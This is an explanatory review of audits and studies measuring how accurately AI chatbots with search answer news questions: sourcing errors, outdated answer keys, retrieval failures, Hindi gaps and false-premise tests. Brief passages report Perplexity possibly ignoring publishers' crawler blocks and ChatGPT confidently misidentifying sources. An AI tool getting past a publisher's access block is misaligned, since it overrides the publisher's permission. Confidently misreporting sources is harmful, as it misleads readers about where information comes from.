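The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots on questions that audiences actually ask. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. In every prompt, each broadcaster asked the chatbot to use its own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted their blocks for the test.

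Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, such as when a cited page did not support the claim. Only 20% had a significant accuracy issue. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, far more than the other chatbots, but sourcing accounted for nearly all of the difference. All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of their answers.

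The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and its own results improved. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31% to 25%. The first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. If each answer is independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 4.1 and 3.7 points, so the overall improvement is probably real, but the improvement in accuracy could be due to chance.

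The second round also used free products, whereas the first had used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. This change probably made the chatbots look worse. But the organisers had to choose the questions further in advance for the second round, so fewer of them were about fast-moving stories, which probably made the chatbots look better.

The error rate an audit reports depends heavily on the questions it asks. Not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, which had struck two months before the test.

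Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems. More than a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each told at least one broadcaster that he was still pope. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer, so the new information had reached the model and slow indexing can't explain the error. In another case, the source was old. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006. The EBU describes both kinds of failure but doesn't count them separately.

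Grading also varied between broadcasters. DW, the German international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of answers and the BBC in 37%, although both tested the same four chatbots in English and shared the 30 core questions. The BBC's figure includes some extra questions, and the two broadcasters asked the chatbots for different sources, so stricter grading by journalists may explain only part of the gap.

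In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, more than a year after the broadcasters had collected the answers.

### Counting every factual error

In May 2026, Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, published a much larger test. *Introducing NewsBench* describes 3,136 prompts to four chatbots on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. About 30% of the answers had at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

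Forum AI reports a 90% failure rate for chatbots on questions about elections, counting an answer as flawed if it is inaccurate, politically slanted or badly sourced. The failure rate for accuracy alone is nearly 36%, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

Forum AI's rule for accuracy is also strict. One wrong date or a share price that is off by a few dollars is enough to fail an answer, whereas NPR judged the central claims and did not check every sentence. Under the strict rule, long answers do worse. If each factual statement has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with n statements contains an error with probability

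1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one error is about 10% for an answer with 10 statements and 33% for one with 40. Two chatbots that are equally reliable per statement can therefore have very different error rates per answer.

Forum AI graded the answers with AI models that it had adjusted until they agreed with human experts 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, so small differences between chatbots' error rates mean little. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would welcome reviewing the underlying data.

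The audits rank chatbots differently. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude did best and ChatGPT repeated false claims in 40% of answers, but in Forum AI's test, ChatGPT did best by a wide margin. Newer models may account for some of the change. A chatbot can also be good at rejecting hoaxes and still get details wrong. The multiple-choice test by Suzgun and colleagues measured yet another skill.

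In Forum AI's results, Claude had the best average score for source quality, yet four in ten of its answers contained a mistake. In one answer, it attributed quotations to Raúl Grijalva, a congressman who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Finding good pages evidently didn't ensure correct answers, but without search records it is unclear whether Claude misread the right page or never opened it.

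### When the answer key is out of date

Auditors who reuse the same questions for years avoid changes in difficulty, but their reference answers (the answers they mark as correct) may go out of date. A chatbot that gives the current answer then loses a point, so an improvement can look like no progress.

Let a be the chatbot's true accuracy, d the share of questions whose reference answers are out of date, and s the chance that the chatbot gives the old answer to one of those questions. If it is equally accurate on the rest, its measured accuracy is

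(1 − d) · a + d · s

Suppose a chatbot's true accuracy rises from 80% to 90% over several years while 10% of the reference answers go out of date. If it never gives the outdated answers, its score rises only from 80% to 81%. A chatbot that still gives them is marked correct on those questions.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, looked for outdated reference answers in five widely used sets of test questions published between 2017 and 2023. One set still gave China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The researchers used a language model to pick out questions whose answers can change, then searched Wikipedia and the wider web in July 2025 for the current answers. They compared these with the reference answers and with the answers of eight language models.

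Between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these time-sensitive questions were out of date. Models were marked wrong for giving the current answer on up to 24% of the questions. GPT-4o mini, the model with the most up-to-date answers, was penalized the most on four of the five sets.

The 64% figure, for a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is doubtful because it conflicts with another result in the same paper. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, made up of 17% where the reference answer differed and 61% where it agreed. If both results come from the same run, the reference answers were current for at least that 61%, so at most 39% can be out of date. The figures for the other four sets range from 24% to 37%, and even those may be somewhat high, because human reviewers found that about one in ten of the answers found by search was wrong.

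The effect on a total score is much smaller, because most questions in these sets have answers that don't change. In TruthfulQA, 19.6% of questions are time-sensitive, and GPT-4o mini was wrongly penalised on 23.1% of those, which lowers its total score by about 4.5 points. In TriviaQA, where only 2.2% of questions are time-sensitive, the loss is less than half a point. But an audit of chatbots with search needs questions that are all about recent facts, and wrong penalties could lower a score on that kind of test by 20 points or more.

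Outdated test material can also raise a model's score. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and some of the passages are old. Without the passage, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, agreed with the current answers slightly more often than with BoolQ's old reference answers. With the passage, it agreed with the reference answers more often than with the current ones, by 12 points. A grader using the reference answers would reward the model for repeating outdated facts.

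Jiang and colleagues tested mostly small models from 2023 and 2024, none of which searched the web while answering, so the penalty may be different for current chatbots. The penalty is likely larger for a chatbot that searches well, because that chatbot will give the current answer more often. NewsGuard, NPR and the broadcasters largely avoid the problem because they check answers to new questions against recent reporting. An auditor who reuses questions can avoid the problem by dating each answer and grading it against what was true that day.

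## What goes wrong when chatbots answer questions about the same day's news

Error rates from repeated audits seldom show why a chatbot got an answer wrong. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues attribute more than 70% of the errors they found in their BBC News study to retrieval, which they call the bottleneck (*Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, project page).

From 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions a day about new stories for each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots, each using its own company's search tool, and collected 12,600 answers. The questions asked for details such as exact figures, places and dates. Each question had five options, and if a chatbot found a different article on the same topic, that article's figure was often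 among the wrong options.

| Chatbot | Correct, all services | Correct, Hindi | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | 6.9% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, but it had also generated the test questions. The researchers estimate that this could have raised its score by about one percentage point, which is more than its lead over Grok.

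### What the scores imply about freshness

The researchers aimed to ask each region's questions at 3 p.m. local time on the day of the story, so the scores above 90% suggest that search tools can find most of the facts in major news stories within hours.

The chatbots made 1,497 errors in 12,600 answers. The researchers judged that in 581 of these errors the chatbot had not retrieved anything relevant enough, and that in another 490 it had used a related source with different details. Even if slow indexing caused all 1,071 of these errors, it would have affected only 8.5% of the answers. The true figure is probably much lower, because poor queries and poor ranking cause the same kinds of error.

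This doesn't mean the right page was in the index 90% of the time, because the models got more than half of the US and Canada questions right even with search switched off. Some questions were about old facts that happened to appear in a new article, such as the average audience of the teen drama *Dawson's Creek* or the size of an 1813 land grant in Florida. BBC stories are also a favourable test, since other outlets cover most of them. A correction that appears only on a local council's website could take far longer to reach a chatbot.

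### Removing the answer options

People don't normally give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On 6 April 2026 the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options. Removing the options lowered accuracy from 86.9% to between 70% and 71%, which more than doubled the error rate.

Lucky guesses explain little of the difference. Suppose the chatbots know the answer to a share k of the questions and pick at random on the rest. Their accuracy with five options is then

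k + (1 − k)/5

An accuracy of 86.9% gives a k of about 83.6%, so random guessing adds only about 3 points. The options must help in other ways. A model can rule some of them out or use them as search terms. They also help when sources publish different figures, because often only one of those figures is among the options.

Stricter marking may also explain part of the drop. The three language models that graded the answers counted a reply such as "I could not find this" as wrong, even though such a reply wouldn't mislead anyone.

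The published figures put Claude second with answer options (93.3%) and fourth without them (about 76%), although the researchers report that the chatbots ranked in the same order both ways. Only a few questions separated Claude from the chatbots ranked near it, so neither position means much.

### The eight kinds of error

The researchers sorted all 1,497 errors from the main test into eight categories.

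| Category | Errors | Share | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | Found little or nothing relevant |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | Used a related source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | Found the right information but submitted a faulty answer |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | Put its own reasoning or beliefs above the retrieved evidence |
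| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | Misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | Confused times or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | Lost a qualifier such as "proposed" |

In one example of source divergence, the researchers asked in Hindi on 9 February what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%. GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a shipping industry site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article by two of the researchers, explains that the site was in English and that figures of 10% to 12% circulate worldwide.

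GPT-5 seems to have read its source correctly. If the retrieved text didn't include the 7% figure, this counts as a retrieval error. But the question didn't name a source or a year, and the share depends on the date and on who qualifies as a working mariner. A careful person who found the same page might well have said 10%. Waiting probably wouldn't help either, because the English pages will stay online and there are more of them.

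Answer formatting errors come mostly from the test itself. When asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 submitted option A but then explained that the answer was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, so anyone who read the explanation would have learned the right answer.

The 1.8% figure for confused or outdated times almost certainly understates how much old information matters. Each error gets only one label, and the researchers say that confusion about time often occurs within source divergence. One published error is probably an example of this overlap. On 17 February, they asked GPT-5 how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir after floods. BBC Arabic put the number at about 180,000. GPT-5 cited reports of 50,000, which looks like a count from earlier in the evacuation, but then chose 10,000,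 which matched neither figure.

### Why Hindi was worse

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. Stanford HAI reports that without GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, the error rate was about 16% in Hindi and 5% to 8% for the other services.

The chatbots did nearly as well in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish as in English, so a general weakness outside English can't explain their poorer results in Hindi. The researchers think the search process misses the Hindi article and returns an English page on the same subject. They don't think the models understand Hindi poorly, since the models write it fluently. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including Hindi news outlets, though it received only about 3% of the citations. Chatbots from different companies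 also tended to make the same wrong substitutions, which fits a shared problem with finding Hindi pages.

Part of the gap comes from differences in the subjects covered. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the chatbots did worse on those subjects in every language. When the researchers compared stories on the same subject, the gap shrank but didn't disappear. They also sent every query from servers in the United States, where a search engine that adjusts results by location may return more English pages than it would in Delhi.

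Product design also matters. *Sources of Truth* (2026) examined the sources that AI services gave for mental health questions in seven languages. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave no sources in 30% of its Hindi responses. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, but Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 in all seven languages. A shortage of pages therefore can't be the whole reason the others sometimes gave so few. These counts don't measure whether the answers were right.

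None of this shows whether Hindi pages are indexed late or are indexed on time but rank badly. If they are indexed late, a Hindi speaker could get a better answer by waiting a day, but if they rank badly, the error would probably remain.

### Publishers that block crawlers

The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that copy its articles without permission. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, more than four times as often as any other chatbot, while three of the six chatbots almost never cited it. Suzgun and colleagues think these differences reflect how far each company complies with the restrictions as much as how well its search works.

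Claude, which never cited the BBC, still answered 95.7% of the US and Canada questions correctly, compared with 96.9% for Grok. It fell further behind Grok in Hindi, 82.0% to 86.0%, perhaps because fewer other outlets carried the same details. But the block can't explain why both chatbots did worse in Hindi. Even Grok, which used the BBC most freely, seldom found its Hindi coverage, making only about two BBC citations a day for Hindi compared with roughly eight or nine for each of the other five services.

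Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran an earlier test of eight AI search tools in February 2025, which CJR described that March in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an extract from each one, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. In an ordinary Google search, every extract brought up the original article in the first three results.

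The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. These rates are much higher than in the BBC study, but this task required the exact source of a passage, whereas a chatbot could answer a BBC question from any outlet that reported the same fact.

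A publisher's permission did not reliably predict whether a tool could identify its articles. The *San Francisco Chronicle* allows OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner has a content deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten extracts. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 extracts from articles that publishers had blocked it from accessing. CJR suggests that Perplexity may have ignored some blocks, but notes that a tool can also learn about a blocked article from other pages that mention it.

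Chatbots can also get around a publisher's block through republished copies. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Chatbots could miss corrections this way, because a newspaper can correct its own page while the only copy the chatbot can read remains uncorrected.

Google could find all the articles, so at least one search engine had indexed them. The other companies' indexes may have lacked some. Slow indexing is unlikely to explain Gemini's results, since it uses Google's search and was completely correct only once, although half of the 20 publishers allowed its crawler. The Tow Center ran each query only once, and all eight tools are now old.

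### Questions with a false premise

The BBC questions described so far were accurate. Real users misremember names and confuse events, so the researchers also tested questions with a false premise. Over four days, they subtly changed US and Canada questions, for example by naming the wrong person, and put 100 of the changed questions to each of four chatbots. They also added a sixth answer option, such as "none of the above" or "insufficient information to answer".

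| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing would score about 17%, so GPT-5 barely beat chance.

One of the altered questions stated that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died aged 84 and asked for his birth name. It was his father, the civil rights leader, who had died. GPT-5 answered "Jesse Louis Jackson" instead of the correct choice, "none of the above". It cited biographical pages about the son without mentioning that he was alive.

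Claude detected the false premise in 78 of 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so in at least 32 cases it detected the problem and still chose a wrong option. The researchers interpret this as a failure to find the true facts or to act on them. The scoring may also contribute, because a chatbot that inferred the user meant Jackson's father might choose "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's birth name, and the researchers would mark it wrong.

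Grok shows the opposite pattern, answering at least 11 questions correctly without detecting the false premise. The researchers attribute this to its search tool, which they say recovered the right facts. But where the right choice was "none of the above" or "insufficient information", a chatbot could also be marked correct because its search found no support for the other five options. Grok's answer can still be useful under either explanation, but a user who is told only that the information is insufficient still believes the false premise.

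The researchers wrote these questions to be hard, and all of them were in English, so the scores aren't estimates of how often chatbots mislead people who make honest mistakes.

### Why more coverage may not correct a false premise

A chatbot bases its search on the question. If it searches for Jesse Jackson Jr.'s birth name, it will find accurate biographies of the son that don't contradict the user's claim that he is dead. More obituaries of his father will help only if the chatbot checks whether the son died, which GPT-5 apparently didn't do.

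Published reports also tend to describe what happened and leave out what didn't. Nobody writes an article to correct one user's mistake, but fact-checkers will debunk a false story that millions have seen. Those fact-checks may be why the chatbots in NPR's test rejected most of the foreign propaganda they were asked about.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a search tool that covered Wikipedia. Accuracy on questions that had answers rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. On questions with a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", the share of responses that properly avoided a direct answer fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. Without one small model, Hermes3-3B, the drop is about 4 points, and two of the nine models improved slightly. The models did better when the search results included text that contradicted the premise,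 so the kind of coverage matters more than the amount.

Newer models have similar trouble. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 multi-step questions that had no valid answer because of a false premise, missing context or a fact that nobody knows. Each model answered with and without search. Depending on the model, search made wrong 20% to 67% of the responses that had correctly identified the problem, and corrected only 4% to 17% of the others.

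Questions with false premises were the easiest of the three types for every model, but GPT-5.4 with search still answered 68% of them as if the premise were true. When a search returned enough evidence to show that a question was faulty, the models kept searching and then answered it anyway in 16% to 42% of cases, errors that a better index wouldn't have prevented.

The test was harsher than normal use in some respects. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, limited them to eight searches and used a copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Several models often used up their searches without answering, though GPT-5.4 almost never did. Failing to answer counted against the models but would not have misinformed anyone.

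### Is retrieval the bottleneck?

On the ordinary BBC questions, the case that retrieval is the main problem is fairly strong. The chatbots gave 11,103 correct answers and made 426 errors that were not classed as retrieval failure or source divergence. If every correct answer relied on sufficient retrieved evidence, the chatbots went wrong about 3.7% of the time when they had such evidence. Some correct answers came from memory or luck, but even if only half relied on retrieved evidence, the rate would be about 7%.

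The error categories are less certain than they look, because language models assigned them and no person checked a sample. Three models labeled each error. All three agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. All three disagreed on the remaining 141 errors, and a fixed order of priority determined the label. One of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro, was also one of the chatbots tested.

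Some of these disagreements don't affect retrieval's share of the errors. If two judges choose retrieval failure and the third chooses source divergence, all three still place the error under retrieval. Even if the priority rule had wrongly assigned all 141 disputed errors to retrieval, its corrected share would still be 62%.

A bias that all the judges share would be more serious. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compared a language model's labels with human ones on 200 wrong answers from systems that retrieve stored memories. The labels matched 85% of the time. The model agreed with people on 147 of the 154 errors that people blamed on retrieval, but on only about 23 of the other 46. Most of the disagreements were about whether a system had failed to retrieve the evidence or failed to use it.

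If the judges in the BBC study made mistakes at those rates, the true share of retrieval errors would be about 47% to 68%, depending on how many of the mislabelled errors they had attributed to retrieval. This is a rough guide, since the systems were different and the BBC study used three judges. But retrieval could plausibly account for half of the errors instead of nearly three-quarters.

The judges also couldn't see the most useful evidence, which was what the companies' search systems returned. Outsiders don't have access to it, so the judges had to infer it largely from the chatbot's answer and citations. If a chatbot opened the right page, ignored it and cited another, the error would look like a retrieval failure.

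An error correctly labeled as a retrieval failure can still result from the model's poor query or poor choice of source. In the mariners example, GPT-5 may have searched in English, which would be a fault in the model, and a complete index of Hindi news might not have helped. Or it may have searched in Hindi and received the English page anyway, which would be a fault in the search engine. Both cases count as source divergence.

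The generator can also worsen an error that begins with missing evidence. One question was when a town councillor in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, could confirm that his wife had survived a school shooting. The BBC reported that it was after 5 p.m. Gemini 3 Pro evidently didn't find this. It took the time the lockdown began, added the "more than two hours" that pupils had spent inside and answered 3:30 p.m. "I don't know" would have been a better answer, but the five-option questions didn't include it.

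Some answers may have been wrongly counted as errors, because the researchers marked them against a single article. The BBC said that *Dawson's Creek* averaged about six million viewers. Grok took the average for each season from Wikipedia, calculated 4.95 million and chose five million, which may well be more accurate. For the land grant of 1813, Grok found a grant of 5 acres, which matches the BBC's 2.02 hectares, and a later one of 350 acres. It chose the larger.

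Discarding such cases would make the chatbots look more accurate but wouldn't change the conclusion much. Even if all 490 source-divergence errors were defensible answers, retrieval failure would still account for 58% of the remaining errors.

The overall percentages also mostly reflect errors by two models. Based on the accuracy scores, GPT-4o mini made about 43% of all errors and GPT-5 another 21%. Stronger models can fail differently. Gemini 3 Pro overrode the evidence in 21.2% of its errors, compared with 6% to 10% for the other models.

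A model's memory should also rarely override the retrieved page when the question is about same-day news. The model has no memory of a figure published that morning, so it often has nothing that conflicts with the page. Older facts that have since changed, such as the name of a company's chief executive, are a harder test, and experiments can deliberately give a model text that contradicts its memory. The classification also leaves out the false-premise questions. GPT-5 got 81 of those 100 wrong, and an important part of the problem was that the models didn't question what the user had told them.

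If the researchers had repeated all 2,100 questions a week later, most errors caused by slow indexing should have disappeared. The count for Ksar el-Kebir might also have improved once more outlets had reported the higher figure. But GPT-5 would probably still have given 10% as the Indian share of the world's merchant mariners.

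## What changes when search is switched off, improved or replaced by the right documents

The judges who classified the BBC errors had to infer what the search tools returned. An ablation avoids that problem because the researcher removes or replaces one part of the system and measures how the answers change.

### Switching search off

Suzgun and colleagues ran the US and Canada questions from all 14 days with and without web search. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, from 89–97% to 51–61%. Guessing would score 20%. Grok 4's accuracy fell the most, with errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 a day on 25 daily questions, and GPT-5's fell the least.

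Lucky guesses make the effect of search look smaller than it is. Adjusting for random guesses as before suggests that the models knew about 39% to 51% of the answers without search and got another 39% to 58% from searching.

In Hindi, GPT-5 lost only 15 points when search was switched off. It scored about 60% without search, much as it did in English, but search improved its score less in Hindi. A small loss can therefore mean that a model doesn't need search or that its search works badly.

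*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) separates search from memory more cleanly. Its 200 main test questions concern events from November and December 2025, are not multiple-choice and usually require facts from several articles. Without search, nine model configurations answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly. With up to five searches and five page visits, they answered between 27% and 84.5% correctly.

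Some of the correct answers given without search were good guesses. One question asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used by drug smugglers. Many models correctly guessed the CIA, probably because the agency has a long history of covert operations abroad.

How much search helps in tests depends heavily on the questions. Without internet access, Gemini 3 Pro got 20.5% on this test but 74.3% on FreshQA, an older set of fixed questions whose answers can change. Many of those answers change slowly enough for a recently trained model to know them.

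A large drop in accuracy without search doesn't mean that search causes the errors that remain when it is on. Grok got about 3% of the US and Canada questions wrong with search. Even if all of those errors came from misreading the right page, its accuracy would still have fallen 46 points when the researchers switched search off. To explain the remaining errors, researchers have to improve the search instead of removing it.

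### Changing the search engine or the model

Zhang and colleagues also gave 13 models the same search engine and limits. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 84.5% depending on the model. Some failures had little to do with reading or reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, sent search commands in the wrong format on 44% of questions.

The search set-up also made a large difference. When the researchers replaced their own search tool with OpenAI's, GPT-5.2 rose from 74% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82% to 40% when they switched it to Anthropic's. The companies disclose too little to explain either change, and the researchers couldn't control how many searches these services ran.

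Such comparisons are easier to interpret when the collection of documents is fixed. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 830 hard questions and a collection of 100,195 documents. Each question describes something through clues scattered over several pages. On average, about six documents contain the evidence for a question, and the collection also includes many misleading pages on similar subjects. Every document needed is in the index from the start, so slow indexing can't cause any of the errors.

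The researchers compared BM25, the keyword formula, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a strong dense retriever. Each search returned five documents, and the model received the first 512 tokens of each.

| Model | Correct with keyword search | Correct with dense retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
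| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

The better retriever helped every model, but upgrading the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 helped more, adding 41 points with keyword search and 35 with dense retrieval.

Much of GPT-5's advantage came from better searching. With the same keyword search engine, GPT-5 ran about 23 searches per question and retrieved 61.7% of the evidence documents, while GPT-4.1 ran about 10 and retrieved 16.4%. Changing the model therefore changes retrieval too.

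Keyword search also turned out to be much better than these results suggest. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) suspected that the earlier test had used poor settings for it. BM25 has one setting for how much repeated words add to a page's score and another for how strongly it adjusts for page length. The usual values suit short passages, but documents in this collection average more than 5,000 words. On 100 of the questions, better values raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%.

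The researchers also let each search return up to 1,000 documents and gave the model separate tools for browsing the list and opening a document. With these changes, GPT-5 scored 74.6% with keyword search, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%. After regrading, the original set-ups scored 58.3% with keyword search and 73.0% with dense search. The researchers chose the BM25 values using questions from the same test, which may have raised the new scores slightly, but much of the apparent weakness of keyword search clearly came from how the earlier experiment used it.

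Hsu and colleagues recorded which evidence documents turned up in searches and which ones the model used. With GPT-5.5, 94.7% of the evidence documents appeared somewhere in the search results. The model saw extracts from 73.6% of them and opened or cited 58.9%. Some of this loss doesn't matter, because an extract is sometimes enough and a model can often answer without every document.

Longer lists of results didn't solve the problem. In tests with GPT-5.4, increasing the list from 5 documents to 1,000 raised the share of the evidence that appeared in the results from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share that the model looked at never rose above 74.7%. If the needed page is 600th in the list and the model never looks at it, the mistake still counts as a retrieval error, even though the search engine found the page.

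Models also differ in how they respond to a bad lead. With the same tools, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 69.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1%. In the cases the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 tended to drop a candidate that didn't fit and return to the original clues, whereas Claude often kept searching for details about it, a problem that a more complete index wouldn't fix.

### Handing over the right documents

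Chen and colleagues gave models the documents known to contain the answer, called oracle documents, instead of having them search. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 14.58% with keyword search to 93.49%. People checked the 54 questions it still got wrong and confirmed that the documents supported the right answer. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 10.4% with the better retriever to 83.25%. About a third of its remaining errors occurred because the documents were too long for it to process at once.

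The way the researchers chose the questions made high scores likely on this test. They started with 1,266 questions and kept the 830 for which they could collect usable documents and people could confirm that those documents supported the answer. On the open web, good sources may disagree, and sometimes no page settles the question.

Finding missing pages explains only part of the 79-point gain. The model also no longer had to plan its searches, got whole documents instead of their first 512 tokens, and saw no misleading pages. The researchers measured the effect of access to whole documents separately. When they let GPT-4.1 open whole documents after a search, its accuracy with dense retrieval rose from 35.4% to 43.6% with the same ranking method.

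Removing misleading pages matters most when deciding what caused an error. Suppose search returns both a correct page and a wrong one, and the model answers from the wrong one. The model may answer correctly when given only the correct page, so the oracle test would attribute the error to retrieval even though search had already found that page.

A third condition would separate the two causes. The researcher would keep the ordinary search results and add whatever pages were missing. In an invented example, the model scores:

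- 60% with ordinary search results
- 80% with the same results plus the missing pages
- 92% with only the right pages

In the oracle test, which replaces the search results with the right documents, the model gains 32 points. Supplying missing evidence accounts for 20 of them, and removing misleading pages accounts for the other 12. Either a search engine that ranked misleading pages lower or a model that judged pages better could prevent the errors those pages cause. The remaining 8% are errors the model makes even with ideal documents.

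*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) made both retrieval and reading harder. It kept the BrowseComp-Plus questions in English, but each question's documents were either in English, for comparison, or translated by GPT-5.4 into one of 11 other languages. The table shows the results for three open models searching with the dense retriever.

| Model | Search, original documents | Search, translated documents | Right documents, original | Right documents, translated |
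|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 11.9% | 90.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 15.2% | 94.7% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 18.0% | 93.9% | 89.2% |

With translated evidence, supplying the right documents raised scores by 66 to 71 points. The models still scored 5 to 13 points lower than with the original documents, so translation had made the evidence harder to use as well as harder to find.

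Finding the right documents accounted for more of the difficulty in some languages than in others. When the evidence was in Yoruba, Qwen3.6 scored 7% with search and 94% with the right documents, so nearly all of the difficulty lay in finding them. In Japanese it scored 4% with search but only 74% with the right documents. The Yoruba and Japanese documents belonged to different sets of 69 questions, which may explain some of this difference.

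These results fit the suggestion that chatbots did worse on the BBC's Hindi questions because their search missed Hindi pages. The support is only indirect because Hindi wasn't included and Lu and colleagues asked all their questions in English. Human reviewers rated the translations highly, but translation mistakes could also explain some of the remaining errors.

### Fact checks that were already online

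In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared curated evidence with ordinary web search. They asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated more than 6,000 claims on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The newest fact checks were from October 2024 and the OpenAI search models were from March 2025, so every fact check had been published for months and some for well over a decade. Slow indexing is therefore very unlikely to explain the errors.

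The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each rating, precision (P) is the share of claims given that rating that deserved it, and recall (R) is the share of claims deserving it that received it. They are combined as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o scored about 0.27 from memory alone. When the researchers gave it the nine most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact articles, it scored 0.90.

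Built-in web search helped less than the summaries did, by an amount that depended on the company. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, which was most of the gain from the summaries. For GPT-4o mini, search added 0.35 and the summaries added 0.66. The two Gemini models tested with search did worse than they did without it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center reports an average improvement of 233% from curated evidence, but that average includes these Gemini models and many models that had no web search, so it doesn't show how curated evidence compares with search that works.

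OpenAI's search often found the relevant fact check. GPT-4o's search version linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and the mini version did so in 44%. The search may have found the article more often than that, because more than a third of the answers had no links. Among the larger model's answers that had links, about 72% included the exact article.

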